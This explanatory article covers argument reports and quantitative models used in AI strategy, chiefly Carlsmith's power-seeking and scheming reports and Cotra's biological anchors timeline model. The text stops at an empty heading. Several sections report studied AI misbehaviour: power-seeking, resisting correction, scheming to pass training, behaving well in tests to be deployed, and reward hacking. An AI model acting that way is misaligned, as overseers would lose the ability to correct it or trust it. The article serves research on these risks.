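# Argument reports and quantitative models in AI strategy decisions

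## What are argument reports and quantitative models, and what decisions were they meant to inform?

Researchers have produced argument reports and quantitative models, mostly since about 2020, to help people decide how to respond to advanced artificial intelligence (AI). An argument report is a long prose document that sets out the premises, or claims, from which its conclusion follows and weighs the objections, with or without probabilities. A quantitative model is a set of equations with stated inputs that computes an output, such as a date or a growth rate. Joseph Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems might seek power over people, with catastrophic results, is an argument report. Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" work, which estimates when very powerful AI will arrive, is a quantitative model, and so is Tom Davidson's simulation of how fast AI would take over human work.

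Carlsmith, Cotra and Davidson all wrote as staff of Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It gave away more than $200 million in 2020 to causes including farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness and AI risk, and its staff had to justify spending money on a technology that did not yet exist.

### Transformative AI and its timeline

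Most of these documents concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Open Philanthropy co-founder Karnofsky (2016) defined the term in a blog post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and added more concrete conditions, any one of which is enough. AI would qualify if it could do, at roughly human cost, the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. It would also qualify if it could replace human scientists in developing some other world-changing technology. The definition concerns effects, so a system with no feelings and large gaps in its abilities could still qualify.

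In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reports that most people new to the definition take it to mean a smaller change than intended. He suspects this is partly due to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to something far more modest. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), Cotra defined transformative AI in terms of tenfold faster economic growth, so that an economy that now doubles about every 25 years would double every two and a half.

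A timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when a stated level of AI will arrive. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) summarized her 2020 forecast as roughly a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. It leaves out how the probability is spread before and after that date. Someone else could share Cotra's median but put only 2 percent on arrival by 2036, and the two would have reason to spend money quite differently.

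Many timelines are based on estimates of computation, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain, which she took from an earlier report by Carlsmith, is about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second. A computer running at that speed for a year would perform about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

### From prose to simulation

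The two formats are the ends of a range, and several well-known works fall between them.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes its argument almost entirely in words rather than numbers. Bostrom, a philosopher, argued that machines far more capable than people could emerge quickly, gain a decisive advantage and pursue goals that are bad for humanity. He attached no probabilities to these steps, so two readers can find every step plausible and still disagree widely about how likely the disaster is.

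Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which he released as a draft in 2021, is also an argument in prose, but he put a probability on each of six premises and multiplied them. For this he needed conditional probabilities, which are the probabilities of claims if certain other claims are true. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a storm at an airport tomorrow, and a 60 percent chance that a given flight leaves late if there is a storm. The chance of both a storm and a late flight is 10 percent of 60 percent, or 6 percent. The 60 percent is the conditional probability, and it may be much higher than the flight's overall chance of delay.

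*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a scenario that describes one course of events, with dates, from the AI systems of the time to systems that automate AI research. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call it the most detailed public statement of the view that scaling up current systems will soon produce human-level AI. A separate timelines forecast by Eli Lifland and others supports its dates.

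Davidson's takeoff simulation (2023) is at the far end. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from automating a small share of human work to automating all of it or exceeding it. In a 2024 list of its staff's key writings, Open Philanthropy describes Davidson's question as how much longer it will take before AI can automate all cognitive tasks, once it can readily automate 20 percent of them. Users can rerun the simulation with different inputs.

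Cotra's model is similar in kind to Davidson's. Cotra released it for comment in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which supplied the model as a Python program. A research organisation called Ought connected the program to a forecasting platform so that readers could see what numbers other people would enter. Cotra's draft also runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*. A quantitative model reaches its conclusion by calculation, but its author may still need a book-length argument to defend the inputs.

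A quantitative model depends on parameters and structural assumptions. A parameter is an input number that a user can change without rewriting the model, such as the yearly fall in the price of computation. A structural assumption is a choice about which quantities the model contains and how they are connected, and changing a parameter cannot alter it. One large structural assumption in Cotra's model is that the date when someone could afford the computation to train a single transformative system can stand in for the date when transformative AI arrives. She told Filan that this date could be too late or too early. Many specialised systems might together transform the economy before any single one could, or a shortage of training data might delay transformative AI after the computation had become affordable. Changing only the price of computation in the model would not account for either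 possibility.

The boundary is less firm than the definitions suggest. One reader of Cotra's draft replied that someone who considers data the bottleneck can still use the model. They would raise the starting estimate of what training requires, then replace Cotra's trend for falling computation needs with one for progress in gathering data. Formally, this changes only parameters, but it gives part of the model a new meaning, and the user has to know the model well to do it.

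### The Worldview Investigations programme

Much of this work came out of one programme at Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had estimated in 2016 that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was 10 percent or more. He admitted that the estimate rested on "a large number of undocumented conversations", so he did not expect to convince many readers. Open Philanthropy was setting priorities partly based on this estimate, and outsiders had no good way to check it.

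Karnofsky announced a remedy in the foundation's review of 2018, *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. It was a function "tentatively called 'worldview investigations'", with Nick Beckstead in charge. Its staff would identify debatable views that strongly influenced the foundation's choice of causes, study the arguments on both sides and produce material that outsiders could criticise. His example was the view that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. He had not settled on a format, but mentioned written reports, recorded conversations and work by contractors as possibilities. He said it would be a major benefit if the exercise changed minds, including those of people at the foundation.

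The work went slowly, and a year later, in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*, Karnofsky called it "significantly more challenging than expected". The questions drew on several academic fields but didn't fit the methods of any of them, so each analyst had to become familiar with several literatures without becoming an expert in them. The team had begun with a number of questions about AI risk but narrowed them to whether there was a strong case for a reasonable likelihood of transformative AI within the next couple of decades. This is why the first reports are mostly about timing. In the next review, *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021*, Karnofsky listed several finished reports and said that the team was turning to the risks transformative AI might pose. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger listed Carlsmith's draft on power-seeking AI and a report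 by Davidson on economic growth.

| Date | Author | Subject | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | David Roodman | Past and future growth of the world economy | Quantitative model |
| September 2020 | Joseph Carlsmith | Computation needed to match the human brain | Prose report built around numerical estimates |
| September 2020 | Ajeya Cotra | When transformative AI will arrive (biological anchors, draft) | Quantitative model |
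| March 2021 | Tom Davidson | When human-level AI will arrive, judged from the history of other technologies | Quantitative model |
| June 2021 | Tom Davidson | Whether AI could cause explosive economic growth | Argument report drawing on growth models |
| 2021 | Joseph Carlsmith | Existential risk from power-seeking AI (draft) | Argument report with probabilities |
| June 2023 | Tom Davidson | Takeoff speeds | Simulation |

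Davidson's takeoff report is the same sort of staff research, though Open Philanthropy's list of key writings does not assign it to the programme. The foundation also paid outsiders. Its *Epoch AI Worldview Investigations* records a grant of $188,558 to Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in machine learning. Its *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) records $225,000 in prizes for essays with new considerations that could influence the foundation's views on AI timelines and risk.

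Open Philanthropy did not necessarily adopt the conclusions of the reports it paid for. Carlsmith and Cotra each said that their drafts did not give the foundation's institutional view, and Open Philanthropy later wrote that it had no institutional view on AI because its staff and grantees often disagreed.

### The decisions at stake

The earliest decision was whether to fund AI safety at all. The field was tiny when the foundation's staff first looked into it in 2015. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the budgets of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million a year each. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that AI risk would probably have remained one of the foundation's focus areas even if he had not believed in the 10 percent probability of early arrival, but he needed that belief to rank the cause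 as highly as he did.

Funders also have to decide how much to give now and how much to invest while they wait for better opportunities. In 2018, Open Philanthropy chose to hold more in reserve while it worked out its priorities. Two of its staff built a model of when to give for areas with nearer-term benefits, such as global health. According to Karnofsky, the inputs included how fast opportunities get worse as more money goes out in a single year, how fast other donors increase their spending, and the return on the foundation's investments. For AI safety, the decision also depends on when transformative AI might arrive, because money held until 2045 cannot pay for preparation if the technology arrives in 2035.

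The choice of which problem to work on depends on the early part of the timeline distribution, and two forecasts with much the same median could favor different plans. When Filan asked Cotra which decisions depended on the timeline, she said the foundation would put more money into AI risk compared with other causes if there was a compelling case for a probability in the tens of percent that the technology would arrive within 10 to 20 years. It could also make more specific bets, because there would be a good chance of already knowing which institutions would build the technology and what kind of system they would train. If there was no plausible story for arrival within 30 years, Cotra said, work that takes longer to show results would become more attractive, such as working with high school students or trying to influence political parties over a long period. The audience would shift from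 today's machine learning researchers to "people whose kids might be AI researchers in 25, 30 years."

Governments must decide whether and when to regulate AI. In a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Technical expertise inside government and the ability to test AI systems are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it is coming soon, while a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers assumes that it is far off. Regulating too late leaves dangerous systems without safeguards, but premature or badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups and obstruct useful research. The case for regulating also depends on how dangerous the systems would be, which Carlsmith's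 report covers and Cotra's does not.

### Three tests

The first test for comparing the formats is how well they expose their assumptions. A reader who rejects a document's conclusion should be able to find the premise, parameter or structural assumption responsible and see how much the conclusion would change without it. Karnofsky had something like this in mind when he set up the programme, since he wanted outsiders to be able to understand and criticise the foundation's reasoning.

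The second criterion is ease of revision: how much of a document someone must redo when a fact changes, and whether anyone other than its author can do it. This matters because evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. Cotra published new timelines within two years of her draft.

The third test is whether funders and governments acted on the document. The best evidence is that decision-makers named the work as a reason for their decision. Readership, citations and praise from other researchers are weaker evidence, because a document can become famous without affecting funding or policy. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts. They think this is partly because an official can learn little from a forecast such as "a 20 percent chance" about whether any particular action would change the odds.

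## How does an argument report reach its conclusion?

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first explained in ordinary language why building machines much more intelligent than people might be dangerous. He then turned this worry into six premises. After about fifty pages of prose, he multiplied their probabilities in a single line and got about a 5 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation.

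### The opening picture

Carlsmith starts from the claim that intelligent agency, the ability to pursue objectives using models of the world, is an extremely powerful force. He points to products of human planning and cooperation such as Tokyo and the Large Hadron Collider. He adds that computers don't have to fit inside a skull or run on about 20 watts, as human brains do.

The other claim is that building agents much more intelligent than humans is "playing with fire". Writers on AI risk often support this by comparing people with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled what happened to mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control much of how AI develops. He concludes only that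 it is reasonable to wonder how well people could control the results.

He also explains why AI differs from other dangerous technology. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't actively resist the cleanup. An AI agent with the wrong objectives might resist correction, because it could achieve more of those objectives if it kept its power. All this shows how a catastrophe could happen in principle but, like the argument of Bostrom's book, doesn't establish how likely one is.

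### What kind of AI the premises are about

The six premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. A system does agentic planning if it "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives", using models of the world. It has strategic awareness if those models represent with reasonable accuracy the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment.

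Under these definitions, AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. A language model that writes a business plan on request counts as a planner only if it chooses its output to further an objective of its own. A group of simple systems can qualify together even if none of them would alone.

Carlsmith deliberately defines "advanced" relative to the world of 2021. Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed a draft by answering Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, suggested the simpler definition of a system that can accurately predict which actions would give it great and lasting power over its users. That wording would have built part of the conclusion into the definition. Carlsmith replied that he wanted to allow for a future in which everyone's defences had also improved, so that an APS system might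 not gain much power.

Carlsmith calls a system's behaviour misaligned if its designers did not intend the behaviour and it results from a problem with the system's objectives. An AI that tries to make money on the stock market but picks the wrong shares is incompetent, not misaligned. He calls a system "practically PS-aligned" (PS stands for power-seeking) if it never seeks power in a misaligned way on any input it actually receives. A "fully PS-aligned" system would meet the same standard on every input that the laws of physics allow.

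### The six premises

Each probability after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The last column multiplies the probabilities down to that row.

| Premise, by 2070 | Assumes | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | – | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 1 | 80% | 52% |
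| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned than ones that would not be but still look attractive to deploy | 1–2 | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems seek power in misaligned ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 1–3 | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 1–4 | 40% | 5.4% |
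| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 1–5 | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40 percent in the fifth row is Carlsmith's probability of human disempowerment if misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. His probability that all of the first five premises are true is 5.4 percent.

Carlsmith chose 2070 to remind himself and his readers that many of them, or their children, should live to see whether the claims were right. He spends little time on the first premise, that APS systems will be feasible by that date. His 65 percent draws on expert surveys and on Open Philanthropy's earlier investigations, including Cotra's biological anchors model, which gave transformative AI a probability of more than 65 percent by 2070. So one input to this argument report came partly from a quantitative model. Carlsmith invites readers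 with other forecasts to use their own number. A reader who is certain of the first premise can replace the 65 percent with 100, which raises the result to 7.9 percent if the other five probabilities stay the same.

Carlsmith uses "incentives" broadly in the second premise. If people want tables and flammable wood is the cheapest material, there are incentives in his sense to make flammable tables, even if nobody wants them to burn. Similarly, companies might build strategically aware planners only because their training methods produce them. Most of his 20 percent doubt comes from the possibility that collections of specialised tools could do the same work without planning or strategic awareness.

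His doubts about the fourth premise come mainly from what he calls warning shots. He expects people to see weaker systems misbehave and to have time to respond, and he thinks companies would try hard to avoid mistakes that cost trillions. He still settles on 65 percent, because many developers, some more cautious than others, would be competing, and he is pessimistic about international coordination. On the fifth premise, he says that a disaster on the scale the fourth describes would look dire, but that the world might "get its act together". He admits he has not thought very much about the sixth.

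The product is a lower bound on his estimate, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For example, someone might build and deploy a misaligned system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

### How seriously he takes the number

Carlsmith calls the estimate "highly-unstable" and asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he assigned low and high values to all the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. His central estimate varied between roughly 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent.

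He gives numbers anyway because he thinks a phrase such as "significant risk" communicates less and makes it harder for people to disagree productively. The instructions to his reviewers likewise asked for rough probabilities rather than words like "plausible" and "unlikely". He seems right that numbers communicate more, but this does not make them more accurate.

He also worries that multiplying the probabilities could mislead, partly because people hesitate to assign very high ones, so each added premise tends to lower the result. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, to which he assigned 65, 35 and 20 percent. The shorter version no longer requires strong incentives, so it covers every scenario in the longer one and some others, and its product should be at least as high. It is slightly lower, at 4.6 percent against 5.1,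 but he rounds both to 5, and the gap is small compared with a range of 1 to 40 percent. He doubted that the check did much to remove bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

Two further doubts concern the whole argument. It describes "a very specific way things could go", and forecasts of that sort are usually wrong. He also discusses the subject mostly with people who already worry about it. He says he tried to allow for both doubts "hazily" in his probabilities, but he doesn't say which premises he adjusted or by how much, so a reader who thinks he allowed too much or too little can't undo the adjustment.

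### Why AI systems might seek power

The report's main causal claim is that if an APS system plans in pursuit of the wrong objectives, we should by default expect it to seek power in some circumstances. Carlsmith calls this instrumental convergence, and it is not one of the six premises. Power helps with almost any objective, and a strategically aware planner can notice this. For example, an AI whose only objective is to send electricity to one town could do so more reliably if nobody could switch it off.

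Carlsmith offers some evidence from an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated world containing blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, yet both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps. Carlsmith notes that the environment was very simple and that it is unclear how much planning the AIs did.

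Carlsmith then considers objections. One is that most people don't devote their lives to gaining power, although they can plan and understand what power is for. He replies that this has much to do with their circumstances. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because they would probably fail, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Another objection is that humans want power because evolution selected for it, and AI will have a different history. He replies that the argument depends on power being useful, not on AI resembling humans. He does accept a stronger form of this objection, which is that developers, unlike evolution, can try to train the tendency away and might find it fairly easy.

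Carlsmith names instrumental convergence as one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead, and Garfinkel found it the least convincing part of the argument. Yet the table has no row for it. A reader who rejects it needs the prose to work out that it supports the third and fourth premises, and must then decide how far to lower the probability of each.

### Where the 40 percent for alignment comes from

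For example, Carlsmith supports the single number he gives the third premise by considering three things designers could try to control: a system's objectives, capabilities and circumstances.

Objectives can go wrong in two ways. First, designers often have to reward a stand-in for what they want. One AI, rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. A better measure of success would fix this problem. Second, a system can learn the wrong objective even when the measure is perfect. Suppose designers train an AI to reach the exit of a maze, and a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze. The AI may learn to look for green arrows instead, and it will go to the wrong place when the arrow is somewhere else.

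Limiting capabilities could help. A system that is good at cancer research but not at hacking or persuasion is much less dangerous than one that is good at all three. But general systems are useful, and developers have strong incentives to keep making them more capable. People already deal with one another by controlling circumstances. A company can safely hire a contractor who cares only about his own income, because it pays him for his work and keeps him away from its bank account. This becomes harder if the contractor is a better hacker than anyone on the company's staff.

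Carlsmith adds three reasons why AI may be harder to make safe than bridges or aircraft. Developers don't understand the inner workings of their systems well. A system might behave well in tests in order to be deployed. A failure could also spread like an engineered virus, which would leave little room to learn by trial and error.

Carlsmith gives the premise a probability of 40 percent, although he thinks full PS-alignment will be very difficult, because the premise concerns only practical PS-alignment. This requires a system to behave well only on the inputs it meets, and he thinks that training hard against any visible power-seeking may help a lot. The premise also compares the difficulty of building a safe system with that of building an unsafe one that looks attractive enough for someone to deploy. Tests should expose many unsafe systems, and companies have reason to fear lawsuits and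 regulators. A system could hide its objectives, but only if it cared about the long term, stood to gain from deployment and escaped detection. Carlsmith weighs these reassurances against profit, competition and the chance that developers overestimate their control.

He attaches no weights to these considerations. The text shows why he did not choose 5 or 95 percent, but the same text could have accompanied 30 or 55 percent, which would have made the final result 3.9 or 7.1 percent. The premises therefore show his reasoning down to a certain level, below which he moves from arguments to a judgement without a calculation.

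Others can reuse the structure of Carlsmith's argument. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that matches his premises to its own closely related claims. One of those claims, that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals, comes closer to isolating the step that his six premises leave implicit.

### A report without a chain of premises

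*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) instead examines a single hypothesis, that an advanced AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith calls this scheming. The report sets out arguments for and against the hypothesis and ends with one probability, about 25 percent.

The 25 percent is Carlsmith's probability that a model performs well "in substantial part" as a strategy for getting power for itself or other AIs. It applies to a model that is somewhat better than human level, coherently pursues goals, and understands that it is a model in training. He also assumes that nobody has strong tools for reading a model's thoughts and that the developers used standard training methods, in which the model first learns to predict data such as text and then learns from human feedback on varied, long, real-world tasks. The figure is not his estimate of the chance that scheming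 will ever occur, or that it will lead to catastrophe.

Carlsmith finds the number of possible goals the most persuasive argument for expecting scheming. A model that wanted as many paperclips as possible over all of time would have a reason to do well in training, so that it could gain power and make paperclips later. So would a model that wanted staples or happiness. Models that do well without scheming need much more specific goals, so there are more ways to end up with a schemer. Carlsmith does not think one can simply count the goals, because training might favour one type of model over another, just as someone who prefers Mexican food may eat at the only Mexican restaurant in a town with ten Chinese ones. He argues more loosely that, because there seem to be many ways to get a schemer, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something in training works against it. He admits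 that this version is "not especially principled".

Scheming may fail to protect the model's goals, since training keeps changing the model while it waits. Carlsmith imagines stacking bricks in a desert for a million years to earn money for charity, while a machine constantly adjusts his brain to make him better at it. He might end up caring mostly about bricks. A schemer also has to do extra reasoning, such as checking whether it is time to act, which could hurt its performance.

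He tries to quantify that last disadvantage. If a model can take 10,000 sequential reasoning steps and needs ten to decide to scheme, scheming uses 0.1 percent of its computation. The benefit would be a simpler goal, which he estimates might save at most 0.0001 percent of the model's parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). He concludes that the disadvantage is probably larger than the benefit, though he calls the calculation "hazy" and says both effects could be too small to matter. The calculation influences the judgement behind his 25 percent estimate, but no formula connects the two.

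Carlsmith reaches his 25 percent estimate by roughly balancing two opposing impressions. Goals that would motivate scheming seem alarmingly common to him, but scheming as an explanation of why a particular model performs well seems quite specific and needs several things to be true at once. He says that he is "just pulling a number from my gut", that he has built no quantitative model, and that the analysis is the report's main contribution.

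Readers can check each argument in *Scheming AIs* and see which way it moved Carlsmith, but they can't recalculate his conclusion. He says that something like the argument from the number of goals accounts for a substantial portion of his probability. A reader who decides that this argument is worthless should therefore end up well below 25 percent, but nothing in the report determines whether that means 15 percent or 2. A reader who changes their mind about a premise in the 2021 report can choose a new number for it and calculate exactly how the product changes.

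The 25 percent also can't simply replace the 40 percent in the earlier report. Deception is only one way a misaligned system could look attractive to deploy, and the two figures depend on different conditions. To connect them, a reader would have to estimate how often developers will build models of the kind described in *Scheming AIs*, how many of the schemers would pass their tests, and how often misaligned systems that don't scheme would pass them too.

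## How does the biological anchors model turn computing trends into a date?

Cotra could not measure how much computation it takes to train transformative AI, because nobody had trained any. She took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and used biology to make six rough estimates of the computation involved, which she called anchors. Her model compares these estimates with what a developer could afford in each year up to 2100. The calculation has four steps:

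1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020.
2. Lower this requirement each year to allow for algorithmic progress, which is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance.
3. Project how many FLOP a developer could buy for one training run, by multiplying the FLOP that a dollar buys by the dollars someone would spend.
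4. Find the year in which the affordable FLOP catch up with the requirement.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) devotes three of its four parts to the first step. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra spent relatively little time forecasting the trends in the other steps. "The methods of 2020" means that year's algorithms and network designs, after researchers have had about two to five years to work out how to apply them.

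### From the brain to a training run

Three of the six anchors estimate how much computation it would take to train a neural network about as powerful as the brain. Cotra put the brain at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and raised the figure to 10<sup>16</sup> for a transformative system, because she expected engineers' designs to be somewhat less efficient than nature's.

She counts these FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which a system takes in as much data as a person does in one second. Epoch AI explains that for a language model, this is the time needed to process three or four words. A model on fast hardware could process thousands of subjective seconds' worth of data in one real second.

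Cotra next estimated the number of network parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Neural networks of a given design do a fairly constant amount of computation per parameter, so she divided 10<sup>16</sup> by about 30 and got roughly 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

Larger networks also need more training data. Cotra's formula is:

Training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*<sup>α</sup>

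*F* is the number of FLOP per subjective second, and *P* is the number of network parameters. *K* and α are constants from research on how data requirements grow with network size; Cotra uses about 1,700 and 0.8 in a worked example. The network has to learn from *K* × *P*<sup>α</sup> data points, and *H*, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds each data point lasts.

The formula implies that a network with 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters needs about 6.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> data points. If each data point lasts one subjective year, or about 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, processing it takes about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The whole training run then takes about 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP. Cotra's median for this case is slightly different, at about 10<sup>38</sup>, because she entered a range of values for each quantity instead of a single value.

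### The horizon length

The effective horizon length is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made a model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets an answer at once. A model that runs a company might have to wait years. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible. She split the possibilities into three ranges, and each became an anchor:

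- The short horizon runs from 1 second to about 17 minutes.
- The medium horizon runs from 17 minutes to about 12 days.
- The long horizon runs from 12 days to about 32 years.

Cotra thought a single model could transform the economy only if it picked up unfamiliar work about as quickly as a person. Standard training methods need far more experience than people do. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, trained on 400,000 subjective years of play, whereas professional players of such games generally train for a few years. Humans evolved the ability to learn quickly through selection over many generations, each months or years long, so Cotra took horizons of similar length as the "naive" default.

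There may be shortcuts, though. Human trainers could reward a model's immediate behaviour, just as adults reward small children for brushing their teeth rather than leaving them to discover the benefit decades later. Skills learned over short periods may also carry over to longer ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, while a typical game takes about twenty, but it played well because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

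Cotra also tried a simple formula for mixing skills of different lengths. It assigns a fixed share of the training data to the shortest skills, the same share of what remains to the next shortest, and so on. A share of 80 percent gives an effective horizon of 15 minutes, while a share of 20 percent gives 4.4 years. She did not determine which was closer to the truth, but judged the medium range most likely.

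### Lifetime, genome and evolution

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while a child grows into a productive adult. Cotra put this period at a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second comes to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. She then multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because existing models needed many lifetimes of data and partly because babies may inherit a head start from evolution. She called the size of this adjustment somewhat arbitrary.

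The result, 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, seemed suspiciously low. Training AlphaStar had taken about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and cost around $1 million, and many companies could have paid far more. Cotra reasoned that if a transformative system needed so little computation, someone would probably have built one already, or at least made a lot of money trying. She therefore ruled out all requirements below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and reduced the probability of those between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup>. This eliminated about 30 percent of the lifetime anchor's probability, which raised its median to 10<sup>28</sup>, and about 10 percent of the short-horizon anchor's. The other anchors hardly changed.

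The genome anchor starts from the fact that evolution searched through genomes, compact instructions for building brains, rather than through all possible brains. A human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so Cotra cut the number of network parameters to 7.5 × 10<sup>8</sup>, one for each byte, but kept the brain's speed and a horizon of one to 32 years. The resulting median is 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> FLOP, about 30,000 times less than for the long-horizon network.

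Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a model as compact as the genome anchor assumes, and she tested the idea on the smaller problem of training a model to learn a new video game as quickly as a person does, with one subjective hour per data point. She estimated that training an ordinary neural network to do this would have cost about $200 million in 2020, so it was unsurprising that nobody had done it. On the genome anchor's assumptions, it would have cost under $3 million. Researchers had tried to achieve this kind of learning in various ways without success, which Cotra counted as substantial evidence against the anchor.

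The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed about 10<sup>21</sup> animals alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performs 10<sup>4</sup> FLOP per second. Over 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, the total is 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP. She thought engineers could use less computation than evolution did, since natural selection is noisy and populations are larger than an efficient search would need. But she did not lower the figure, partly as an "easy fudge" for computation she might have missed.

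### Medians, halving times and weights

Each anchor has its own rate of algorithmic progress and a limit on total progress by 2100. An anchor's weight is Cotra's probability that the true requirement is roughly what it predicts.

| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Requirement halves every | Largest reduction by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10<sup>28</sup> | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 5% |
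| Neural network, short horizon | 10<sup>31</sup> | 3 years | 100-fold | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 2 years | 1,000-fold | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10<sup>38</sup> | 2 years | 10,000-fold | 15% |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 2 years | 100,000-fold | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | – | – | 10% |

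Secondary accounts don't always match these figures. Epoch AI, for example, reverses the weights of the short and long horizons and gives their medians as 10<sup>32</sup> and 10<sup>37</sup>.

Cotra set the weights by judgment rather than calculating them from data. She first estimated about a 90 percent chance that the evolution anchor's computation or less would be enough, and about an 80 percent chance that the long-horizon network's or less would be. She then chose weights for the four anchors that needed the least computation, which left 15 percent for the long horizon and 10 percent for evolution. She could see how someone might put the 80 percent closer to one third. The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that even repeating evolution's computation would fail, in which case she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

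The halving times involve judgement too. Cotra relied heavily on *AI and Efficiency*, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance at recognising images had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can measure and directly improve efficiency at image recognition, but could not do so for a system that did not exist. Training such a system might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

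### What a developer could afford

The model's main projections begin in 2025. Cotra expected the most expensive training run that year to cost $1 billion and a dollar to buy 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, which gives a budget of 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Prices had recently fallen more slowly than in earlier decades, but the faster trend had lasted a long time and continued through several changes of hardware. Chips designed for AI would also lower prices, and new technologies such as optical computing might too. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar compares Cotra's inputs with those from a forecasting tournament and notes that Cotra considered her hardware forecasts the least robust numbers in her report, especially those for after 2040.

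Spending on a training run would double every two years at first. Cotra estimated how much companies might pay for a whole project to produce a transformative model, and what share would go on the final training run. She capped spending on one run at 1 percent of the largest national economy, by comparison with megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Once spending reached the cap, it could grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3 percent a year. She also limited the fall in computation prices to roughly a millionfold from their 2025 level. The amount of affordable computation therefore rises steeply for a couple of decades and then more slowly.

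### Where the curves meet

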